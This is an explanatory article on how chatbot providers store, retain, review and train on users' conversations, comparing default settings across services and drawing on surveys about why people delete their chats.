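# Deleting AI chat histories: does it protect users, and what is lost for model improvement?

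## What does a chatbot service store?

An AI chatbot is an online service in which a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, replies to what a person types. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the user's phone or laptop sends every message there. Most services then save the conversation to the user's account and let the user reopen it later.

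Many people delete their conversations with chatbots. Whether this protects them, and what the provider loses, depends on what the provider stores. A chat looks like a single item on the screen, but the provider can store it in about ten forms, and the delete button does not remove all of them.

### One message and the copies it leaves

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a letter to her brother Tom, who refuses to share the cost of caring for their mother. Their mother has just been diagnosed with Parkinson's disease, and the woman attaches a PDF from the clinic.

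Outsiders know what chatbot services store mainly from what the providers publish. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five services using their policies, help pages and settings screens, but did not audit the systems behind them. A list of stored data compiled this way may have gaps.

Chatbot services collect technical data along with the text of a chat. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, lists the IP address (the number of an internet connection, which also gives a rough location), the browser, the time of the request, the device and the features a person uses. These logs help a company run the service and notice unusual logins.

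The service has to hold the conversation at least while the chat goes on, because the model remembers nothing between turns and needs the earlier exchange again with each new message. Providers may keep more than the questions and answers. The June 29 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also covers the "thinking steps" the model produces before it answers, and data from other services that the user has connected. If the chatbot searches the web, a fragment of the conversation also goes into the search query. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), agents turned long prompts into short search queries, using terms from the earlier conversation. A query about the price of Parkinson's care could reach a search company this way.

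Afterwards, the woman sees her chat history, the list of past conversations beside the chat window, which lets her pick up the letter again tomorrow. The smallest part of it that a user can delete varies by service. In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined six chatbots in late 2024 and found that Gemini let users delete a single question and its answer, while ChatGPT let them delete only whole conversations. ChatGPT also stores more than the text of conversations. The 300 people who donated their data for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their European right of access to get it from OpenAI. They received their profile details, every message with its time and the model that answered, a list of the chats they had shared with others, their ratings of answers, and the files they had uploaded or generated.

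Besides the history that users see, a chatbot provider stores chats in its own back-end databases. According to Anthropic's undated help page *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat disappears from the history immediately and from the back-end systems later. Providers may also keep backups. Google says it keeps encrypted backups for disaster recovery, and data can remain there for a time after it is deleted from the active systems.

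The service keeps a separate copy of the clinic's PDF so that the model can refer to it again. If the woman puts the PDF in a project, a Claude workspace for grouping chats and documents, it no longer belongs to any one conversation.

Memory differs from all of these because it is something new that the service writes about the user. Li and colleagues call it derived data. The model picks out what may be useful later and stores a short, reworded note, which the service can supply in other chats. From the letter to Tom it might keep "User's mother has Parkinson's disease". People seldom ask for such notes. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They searched the message just before each entry for phrases such as "remember this" in four languages, allowing for some typing errors,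 and found a request in 4.64% of cases. They will have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change the overall finding. They also noticed that the notes record temporary things as permanent. For example, if someone asks once about a cough, the note says that the user has a cough. Since their data ended in February 2026, OpenAI has moved to a system that builds its memory in the background from many conversations together, which makes it harder to trace a note to the chat it came from.

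Memory entries can be sensitive. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 28% of the ChatGPT memory entries it examined contained personal data as defined by European law. Seven percent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These shares are approximate because a model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

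Automated systems also check messages for fraud and other misuse, which creates more data. Anthropic keeps safety scores for chats that its systems flag as breaking its rules, and lists those scores separately from the text. Such systems would almost certainly not flag the letter to Tom.

People read some of the stored chats. Google sends some to trained reviewers, including contractors, who judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before contractors see it, which protects the user's identity but also means the reviewed copy can no longer be found through the account. OpenAI says authorised people may open a conversation to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support, to handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models.

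Rating a response can create another copy of the conversation. If a user gives a response a thumbs-up, the whole conversation may be used for training even if the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stores data associated with feedback separately from the chat.

If the user allows training, the chat can also enter a training dataset, a collection of text the provider uses to build later models. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in these datasets first, and Anthropic stores such chats in de-identified form, unlinked from the account and without obvious identifiers. The remaining text can still reveal personal details. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people and removed every message that a model flagged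 as stating the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed the writers' countries from the remaining messages, and was right for 95% of the Indian users and 53% of the Pakistani users. A country alone doesn't identify someone, but most of these people had not stated theirs in the messages the model read.

The last thing stored is the trained model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, and the letter to Tom is not kept there as a file that someone could open. But models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data, which researchers call memorisation. Li and colleagues recount an earlier case in which a programmer typed a classmate's name and the coding assistant completed it with that classmate's school ID. Anthropic states that a user's data stay in models it has already trained, even if the user later switches training off.

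### Deletion by the user, deletion by the service, and training

People often confuse three decisions about these copies. In user deletion, the service removes a chat because the user asked. In automatic deletion, the service removes it after a fixed time, without a request. The third decision is whether the provider may put the chat into datasets for training later models, which need not depend on how long the chat stays in the account.

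The woman could switch training off and keep her chat for years, in which case the provider would delete nothing and no new model would learn from it. She could leave training on and delete the chat next week, but a de-identified copy may already be in a dataset by then. Or she could do nothing and let a timer clear her old chats, though the provider may have trained on the letter before the timer ran out.

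Real services only partly separate the settings for history, storage time and training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a training switch that is separate from the controls for exporting data or deleting an account, and users who turn it off keep their history. Google lets Gemini users choose how old their chats can get before it deletes them. But Li and colleagues found that the Gemini switch that stopped training on future chats also stopped those chats from appearing in the saved activity. Several services also offer a temporary chat mode, which keeps the conversation out of both history and training, and the provider deletes its own copy after a short time. Christakis's first of ten recommendations to providers is to separate history, storage time and training. While these settings are linked, users who only want to opt out of training may have to give up their saved chats.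 Users who delete their saved chats may also wrongly believe that this settles whether the chats are used for training.

### How a chat archive differs from a search history

Search engines recorded what people looked for long before chatbots existed. One reason to treat chats separately is that prompts tend to be much longer than search queries. According to a 2020 industry figure cited in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), 82% of US search queries had three words or fewer. Nearly 80% of the prompts in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* had more than 20 terms. The samples are not matched, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The woman might have typed "parkinsons care cost" into a search engine, but she gave the chatbot the diagnosis, the quarrel, her brother's name and the clinic's letter because it could not have written anything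 useful without them.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure this kind of disclosure in detail. It sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. A commercial detector found personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses or access keys, in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already run an automatic pass to remove it. Almost 15% touched on sensitive subjects that these detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

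The 70% figure is probably too high for ordinary chats. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, many of them from requests for stories, and the detector could not distinguish invented names from real ones. WildChat also required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that some people may have used it for things they would not do under their own login. The breakdown by task is more informative. Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, tasks that few people would think of as confiding in anyone, because people paste in whole emails or source files with the author's name and address at the top.

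A newer study uses complete histories from ordinary accounts. Zaman and Garimella paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT exports in February 2026, and a model labelled all 1,242,109 messages. It found personal information in 34.5% of them. That is about half WildChat's rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the newer study counts single messages and defines personal information differently. Work and education accounted for a quarter of the flagged messages, habits for 19%, and mood and state of mind for 12%. Family life and physical health accounted for about 4% each, or roughly 17,000 messages. About 8,000 messages contained account credentials. The true rates could be higher, because the volunteers were willing to give researchers their entire history and their exports presumably left out anything they had already deleted.

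Such figures depend heavily on the definition. For example, Zaman and Hoque used the same round of donations and found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. They counted whole conversations and included diet, exercise, and any age or occupation given to frame a health question. High-risk conversations, those that mentioned a stigmatised illness, a named hospital or a patient number, made up 3.62%.

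A chat can also reveal personal details that its writer tries to withhold. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) created 240 fictional people from a US health survey. One model played each person in a conversation with a chatbot about their troubles and was told to treat personal details as private. Another model read each conversation and tried to reconstruct the person's profile. It could recover between 33% and 41% of the 21 attributes in a profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Short conversations revealed about as much as long ones. No real people took part, and a model playing a guarded patient may reveal more or less than a real patient would.

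Chats and searches look about equally useful for sorting users into groups. For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google Search histories, and they asked a model to guess the same facts from each source. They scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. Chats did better for age (0.54 against 0.44), education (0.78 against 0.73) and voting preference (0.52 against 0.46), while searches did better for income (0.62 against 0.56) and religion (0.75 against 0.71). These gaps are small for so few people. However, the test left out messages in which people had stated such facts about themselves, which are common in chat archives.

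Chat histories also contain information about people other than the user. *Trust No Bot* includes examples such as a teacher's recommendation letter for a student and a business message that names the other party to a price negotiation. Google acknowledges that answering a request can mean processing personal data about others that the user has supplied. Tom cannot find or delete the chat about his refusal to pay, because it is not stored in an account of his.

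## How long are chats kept by default, and for what uses?

By default, ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a help page from early November 2026. Gemini deletes them after 18 months. Claude leaves them in the user's history and may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years. These rules change often. Since the summer of 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft have both changed whether they train on chats by default, in opposite directions.

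The table gives the defaults for an adult with a personal account who deletes nothing. Most rows come from the providers' own pages. The Meta AI row comes from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers policies as of May 2025, and the DeepSeek row comes from Christakis. The Grok row relies mainly on a consumer FAQ from May 2025 (xAI, 2025), so it is the most likely to be out of date. The Copilot row describes the app that Microsoft introduced on August 18, 2026. A dash means that the named source does not make the rule clear.

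| Service | Retention period | Training by default | How to refuse training | What refusing costs | Temporary chats | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat | Yes | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Nothing; history stays | Out of history and training; copy for up to 30 days | OpenAI, Nov 2026; OpenAI, May 2026 |
| Gemini | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes for text, no for audio and Live video | Switch off "Keep activity" | Chat history, some connected apps, remote-browser tasks | Out of history and training; copy for 72 hours | Google, Oct 2026 |
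| Claude | Until the user deletes the chat; de-identified copy for up to 5 years if training is on | Yes | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve Claude" | No stated loss | "Incognito": out of history and training | Anthropic, Jul 2026; Christakis, Feb 2026 |
| Copilot (new app) | No period stated | No, for foundation models | No action needed | Nothing | – | Microsoft, from Aug 2026; Microsoft, Oct 2026 |
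| Meta AI | As long as Meta needs the data | Yes | No clear route | – | – | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Grok | As long as the user wants | Yes | Settings, "Improve the model" | Nothing; Grok still works | "Private Chat": out of history and training; deletion within 30 days | xAI, May 2025; Christakis, Feb 2026 |
| DeepSeek | – | Policy allows it; default unclear | Policy grants a refusal; steps unclear | – | – | Christakis, Feb 2026 |

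### How providers tie storage to training

OpenAI treats how long it stores chats separately from whether it trains on them. It sets no time limit on ordinary chats, and archiving a chat does not change how long OpenAI stores it. A user who switches training off keeps their whole history. The drawback is that after ten years of use, a person would have ten years of conversations in one account unless they had deleted them.

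Google limits how long it stores chats, but a single setting, "Keep activity", controls both chat history and training, so users can't keep their history without allowing training. Li and colleagues noted this link in late 2024, and it was still there in October 2026. With the setting off, Google stores each chat for 72 hours, so a user can't reopen it the following week. Gemini uses only the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its replies, loses its connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, and can no longer carry out tasks in a remote browser. By contrast, Google does not train on audio, or on video and shared screens from its spoken Live mode, unless the user agrees.

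How long Anthropic keeps chats depends on whether the user allows training. If the user allows it, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. If the user refuses, the period is usually given as 30 days, which seems odd because someone who refused last year can still open last year's chats.

The 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, and Anthropic has up to that long to remove it from back-end storage. It names no limit for chats the user doesn't delete. Christakis likewise treats these periods as limits on back-end data that do not affect access to the history. But the study's summary describes opting in as extending storage from 30 days to five years, and King and colleagues give 30 days as the retention period for people who refuse. A reader of either could easily conclude that Claude deletes old chats every month, though Anthropic describes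 no such deletion. Claude's visible history works much like ChatGPT's.

The five-year period applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes after allowing training. So if the woman resumes the chat about her letter next spring to adapt the letter for another relative, that chat becomes subject to the five-year period.

### Is training on chats still the norm?

King and colleagues tried to find out how long six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) keep chats by default and what they use them for. In May 2025, they started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened new accounts to find documents that appeared only during sign-up or in the settings. This gave them 28 documents, six from OpenAI. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member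 checked each person's coding.

King and colleagues' main finding was that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Amazon is the doubtful case because its privacy policies don't mention training on chats. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot about using interactions to improve services, "including AI models", but their summary table lists the company as "not specified". The paper is also inconsistent about Google, which has no clear way to refuse according to the text but does have one according to the table. These inconsistencies don't undo the main finding, but they show how hard the documents are to read, even for specialists going line by line.

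King and colleagues also found that four of the six companies appeared to train on chats by people under 18, though Google asked teenagers to opt in first. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Their summary table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but they add that all six companies seemed to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

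Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only when users sent feedback. In August 2025, while the study was in preparation, it announced that it would train on them by default and let users opt out. It later moved the effective date from September 28 to October 8.

Christakis gathered documents and screenshots for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek between February 1 and 23, 2026. The comparison covers text chats by adults on consumer plans. It leaves out Copilot and Meta AI because Microsoft and Meta build them into larger products whose rules also matter. Christakis concluded that every major provider now trained on chats by default. DeepSeek fits that conclusion least well. Its policy allowed training and mentioned a right to refuse, but its public documents did not make clear whether training was on by default.

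Microsoft has since departed from this pattern. In its new Copilot app, Microsoft does not train foundation models, the large general models behind such products, on prompts, answers or file contents, and users do not have to opt out. Microsoft moves their existing chats to the new app. The older app, which some people still use, stores chats for 18 months and trains on them unless the user objects. Microsoft exempted some countries from this, including Brazil, Nigeria and South Korea.

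Microsoft's promise makes the 2025 finding out of date for one of the six companies, and it is a better default for people who never open their settings. As worded, though, it covers only foundation models and would not rule out using chats for smaller models that do other jobs. Microsoft also gives no retention period for the new app, whereas the old one had a stated limit of 18 months. A Copilot user may therefore have gained protection from training but lost automatic deletion.

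### What a refusal leaves in place

Turning off training mostly affects future chats. OpenAI, Google and xAI each promise not to train on new conversations. Anthropic also promises, in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, to stop using previously stored chats, except in training that has already started. OpenAI makes no such promise about chats a ChatGPT user had before opting out.

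Giving feedback can also override a user's choice to opt out of training. In ChatGPT, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, so if a woman rates the last line of a letter she drafted there, OpenAI may also train on what she wrote about her mother's diagnosis. Christakis found the same rule for xAI's Grok on the social network X, and noted that it appeared on a help page rather than beside the opt-out switch.

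If a user who has turned off Google's "Keep activity" setting sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, along with any uploaded files and material from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google uses it to improve its products and keeps it for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. Microsoft says it may use feedback to improve the new Copilot but not to train the foundation models.

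Providers have a fair reason to want some context, because a developer can learn little from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer that prompted it. But that reason justifies collecting only the exchange the user rated, not the rest of a long conversation or a whole day of chats.

Google also states that Gemini's settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Even when a user turns Keep activity off, Google can still take information from their chats, remove the link to the person, and use the result. Yet Google promises not to improve its AI models with future chats while the setting is off, provided the user sends no feedback. Both statements can be true if Google treats a chat and the anonymised data made from it as different things, but a user is unlikely to guess that from the setting.

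How much this matters depends on the form of the anonymised data. A count of people who asked about Parkinson's disease last month would reveal nothing about the woman, but an edited version of her letter could reveal a good deal, as Zaman and Garimella's guesses about countries suggest. Google does not specify in its privacy notice which kind it makes.

All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read chats even if the user has refused to let them be used for training. After a refusal, OpenAI no longer opens conversations to improve its models, but it may still open them for its other reasons. It says that it logs all access and limits it to authorised people who have had privacy training. At Google, switching off Keep activity stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve its services. They may still read chats, including temporary ones, to protect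 Google, its users and the public.

Users of Microsoft's older Copilot app cannot opt out of human review. Microsoft also lets outside research organisations examine conversation logs, for example to study how people look for extremist material. xAI lets a limited number of staff read Grok chats to improve its models, investigate security incidents or misuse, and meet legal duties.

Reviewers often see more than the provider's description implies. King and colleagues describe an investigation in which contract workers who read chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the workers shared. Google disconnects chats from accounts before contractors see them, but a chat may still contain the writer's name. In Christakis's comparison, only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface, telling them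 not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see.

### Temporary chats

A user can keep one sensitive conversation out of training by using a temporary chat, without changing other settings. Claude's incognito chats, for example, stay out of training even when the user has allowed training in general. Retention varies by provider. Google stores a temporary chat for 72 hours, partly so it is available after a system failure. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and xAI deletes Private Chats from its systems within 30 days.

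A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use information from before the chat began. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, from October 2026, the user chooses between two versions before sending the first message. The personalised version can draw on existing memories and custom instructions, which may include details such as a mother's illness. The unpersonalised version uses neither. In both, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Neither version creates new memories.

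Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which follows the account's training setting. If the woman starts the letter in a temporary chat and then saves it, OpenAI may train on it unless she has already opted out of training. Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data to other companies, which follow their own rules and may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

### Chats and advertising

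Providers can use old chats to select ads as well as to train models. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free plan and its cheaper Go subscription. Christakis found that OpenAI had switched ad personalisation on by default, and that when memory was also on, the company used past chats and stored memories to select ads.

OpenAI has evidently not dropped the idea, since its privacy help page in early December 2026 still directed readers to a separate page about ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI says on the same page that it does not sell user data or share conversations with advertisers. This is compatible with what Christakis described, because a company can use the letter to Tom to decide that someone should see an ad for home care without showing the letter to the advertiser.

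Microsoft shows ads in the new Copilot to people without a Microsoft 365 subscription. It bases generic ads on the latest part of the current conversation. Personalised ads may also draw on the chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data the user has chosen to share. Users can switch personalised ads off, and Microsoft does not show them to anyone under 18. Microsoft has stopped training its foundation models on consumer chats, but it may still use those chats to choose ads.

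Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its platforms. Google said in October 2026 that it was not using Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users clearly if this changed. xAI said in 2025 that it did not share user data with third parties for marketing, but this does not rule out xAI using the data for ads itself.

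Jennifer King, lead author of the 2025 policy study, illustrated the worry in Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*. In her example, someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, the system classes that person as having a health problem, ads for medicines follow, and eventually the information reaches an insurer. King did not report an actual case. The early steps are plausible wherever a provider picks ads from past chats. The last step would require the data to leave the company, or an insurer to infer something from who clicked on an ad, and the policies here do not show that happening.

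Microsoft says its older app filters out content about health, ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics when it personalises conversations. It does not mention this filter when describing ads in the new app.

### Business accounts

OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets developers build its models into their own software, unless the customer opts in. xAI also excludes its business customers' content from training. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying customers get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. However, individuals who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro fall under the consumer rules, so OpenAI trains on their chats unless they opt out.

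An employee may still have less privacy in a work account than at home, because the employer has its own ways of seeing chats. An organisation can set a retention policy that determines when ChatGPT removes them. Eligible Enterprise customers can also retrieve employees' temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool, even if they have set a different retention period. In Copilot for work accounts, a temporary chat disappears from the employee's view, but Microsoft 365 still captures audit events for the interactions, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot's Temporary Chat* (2025).

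Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, a contract under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after responding. But when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several customers had such contracts, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

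## Why do people delete chats when storage is unlimited?

Most chatbot users will never negotiate a zero data retention contract, but they can delete their chats. People once deleted emails because their mailbox was full, whereas deleting a chat saves users neither money nor disk space. Someone who deletes a chat usually wants to keep another person from reading it later, or to keep the service from bringing it up when they would rather it didn't. For example, the woman might delete her letter to Tom because he could see it when he borrows her laptop.

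### How many people delete their chats?

Nobody outside the companies seems to know what share of chats users delete, or how soon. No provider appears to publish these figures, and they can't be worked out from donated chat histories. The remaining evidence is surveys that ask people whether they have ever deleted a chat.

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting only people worried about it. Thirty-one percent said they had deleted their chat history, the most common of eight protective steps, ahead of removing sensitive details from prompts (27%). Only 7% had opted out of training. About half knew they could delete their history, so most of those who knew had probably done it at some point. But the question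 doesn't distinguish someone who cleared the list once in two years from someone who clears it every night.

Deleting chats seems to be more common among people who confide in chatbots. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who used a chatbot for emotional support at least monthly. Each person rated four of nine privacy controls and said which they had used. Of those who rated a control for deleting conversations, 46% had used it to remove emotionally sensitive ones. This figure is rough because only about 160 people would have rated each control.

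For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all said they shared more with it as a result, and most took no steps to protect their privacy in those conversations.

### Hiding chats from people nearby

The best-documented motive is embarrassment, and users often fear being read by someone they know. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 and interviewed 36 Koreans who shared a chatbot subscription, mostly with family, friends or colleagues. Everyone on a shared login sees the same list of chats. Many sharers thought they should leave each other's chats alone, yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted opening them.

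Song and colleagues interviewed only people who shared chatbot accounts. Some deleted chats, used temporary ones or opened a separate free account for private questions. One deleted everything so that nobody would form the wrong impression, such as "she only works", or notice gaps in her knowledge. Another had asked the chatbot to take sides in an argument with a girlfriend, who read the chat and objected. The study can't show how common such deletion is among people with their own accounts.

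Sharing a phone can also lead people to delete chats. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that ran inside WhatsApp. One participant who shared a phone deleted messages as soon as she read them, another archived the chat, and a third deleted it when the study ended. Three others left their chats alone because they shared the phone only with a female relative. Participants with their own phones neither deleted nor archived anything. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people decide whether to delete based on who might pick up the phone.

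Kwesi and colleagues' participants described the same threat, mentioning a "snoopy spouse" and relatives who might go through a phone after its owner's death. One participant pointed out that victims of domestic violence may need to find support and then remove every trace before a partner searches the device. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who relied on chatbots for emotional support. One worried that anyone who logged in could read all of her "deepest fears and insecurities".

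Some people want to hide chats from themselves. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, 50 participants explained their ratings by saying they didn't want to revisit past feelings. One called the saved record a "cringe archive". Another liked anonymous chats because they could vent without being reminded of it later.

A user with any of these motives needs the chat to disappear from the screen, and the delete button does that straight away. A copy that stays on a server for another month matters much less to them, unless the chatbot later mentions something it stored as a memory.

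### Leaks and training

People also worry about strangers and companies seeing their chats. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US ChatGPT users to rate 14 kinds of personal information. Eighty-two percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated them above emails and social media posts. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal matters.

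Tran and colleagues also gave each person 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their chats. The scenarios varied in seven features, based on contextual integrity, the theory that people judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Participants minded less if they had consented, or if someone had anonymised the chats or removed personal details. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to the sharing itself, whoever benefits. They did not vary how long the recipient or OpenAI kept the chats, so the 82% figure supports careful handling in general but can't show that users want shorter storage.

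People worry more about leaks than about training. Malki and colleagues asked people how concerned they were about each of ten scenarios. Sixty-three percent were quite or very concerned about a cyberattack that put chat histories online with names and email addresses, compared with 9% for the use of chats to train models. Nearly three-quarters were only slightly concerned about training or not concerned at all. Commercial uses worried more people than training did, with 59% quite or very concerned about a company selling predictions from budgeting chats to credit agencies.

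Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, studied what people say without a researcher's prompting. They collected about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to July 2024, and trained a classifier that identified 30,240 of them (1.2%) as being about security or privacy. They used a second model to sort these by topic. Data collection came up in 43.7%, use of the data in 22.5% and retention in 9.5% (roughly 2,900 posts).

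These discussions rose and fell with events. Concern about sharing data with other companies rose after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT prompted more discussion of data protection law. In early 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and one user who saw unfamiliar titles planned to delete their whole account. People who post in such a forum are unusually engaged, so even the low share of privacy posts probably overstates how often ordinary users think about privacy.

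Fear that chats will be used for training seems to be a weak motive for deleting them. When researchers interviewed 19 users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), only three mentioned memorisation before the interviewer did, and most of the others remained unconcerned after hearing it explained. Some of Kwesi and colleagues' participants did resent training, and 24 objected to giving a company valuable emotional material for free. But deletion is a poor way to address that complaint, since a separate setting usually controls training.

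Users nevertheless prefer deletion to a training opt-out. Kwesi and colleagues found that the odds of a higher protection rating were a quarter as great for an opt-out as for a delete button. Many participants didn't understand how training worked, and some first learned that it happened when they saw the opt-out. Because the comparison is with deletion, it doesn't show that an opt-out is worse than no control. The findings do suggest why far more people delete than opt out, since a conversation disappearing from a list is easier to picture than what an opt-out does.

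### Unwanted personalisation and clutter

A stored chat can also make later answers worse. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews with 18 people aged 19 to 27. One had asked a chatbot about combustion, and the subject later turned up in unrelated coursework. Another was writing code and eventually started over in a new environment because the chatbot kept returning to the first set of requirements. Some participants opened a new chat whenever the model got stuck because they believed it remembered nothing between conversations. That was reasonable to believe of early chatbots, but with memory switched on, a new chat may still draw on old ones.

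Cao and colleagues heard a more painful example from a man who had asked a chatbot how to handle grief after his father died. Later, when he wanted a quick answer about something else, the chatbot's sympathy carried over, and he did not always want it. A few other participants described chatbots bringing up sensitive subjects at the wrong moment.

There is less evidence that people delete chats to reduce clutter. According to *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026), a collection of chats starts out small enough to browse and grows until the user needs search. In *Promptile* (2026), participants' exported histories contained an average of 192 prompts from about one month of use, with a range from 41 to 594. A list that grows this fast soon becomes a nuisance, and presumably some people tidy it. But the users in these studies seldom gave tidiness as their reason for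 deleting chats, and better search or folders would solve the problem without deleting any.

### Reasons to keep chats

The strongest reason to keep a chat is that it may be useful again. *Promptile* is based on the idea that people can recover and reuse prompts that worked. The woman may want her letter to Tom when she next has to write to him, and the chat also contains her rejected drafts and the details from the clinic.

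Continuity matters most to people who use chatbots for support. In *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025), all 14 teenagers in the study wanted the chatbot to store past conversations in some form. One wanted to reread its advice and keep working through the steps. Another suggested that it ask permission before saving, and a third sometimes deleted ChatGPT conversations by hand. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) were also divided, with several wanting to remove conversations and six hoping the chatbot would keep a complete record. One proposed blocking certain memories for a while and restoring them later, which neither a delete button nor a deletion timer can do.

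Losing a chat record can be painful. One participant in a study by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew the model behind it, he tried to rebuild the character on another service and got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". The case is only indirect evidence about deletion, because OpenAI changed the model and did not erase his chats, but it shows that some users value their accumulated history for its own sake.

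The same person can want a chatbot both to remember and to forget. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants welcomed a memory switch because it would keep secrets safe, but added that a chatbot without memory could not develop a relationship with its user. In Cao and colleagues' interviews, another participant who had lost a father valued a chatbot's recall of earlier conversations about the death, which the man above had found misplaced. No single retention period suits both of these people, or even the same person all the time.

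### Why people keep what they would rather delete

People rarely think about deletion when they type. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers gave ten people tasks containing sensitive material. Without a panel that pointed out the sensitive details, eight of the ten showed no sign of considering whether to protect them, and they shared most of them. They wanted to finish the task. Any regret would have to come later, when the chat was already in their history.

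People can leave unwanted files in cloud storage until something reminds them the files are there. In *Forgotten But Not Gone* (2018), Khan, Hyun and colleagues showed 100 people ten files each from their own Dropbox or Google Drive accounts. The participants had forgotten that half of the files were there, and 83% wanted to delete at least one of the ten, though one file in ten is a low bar.

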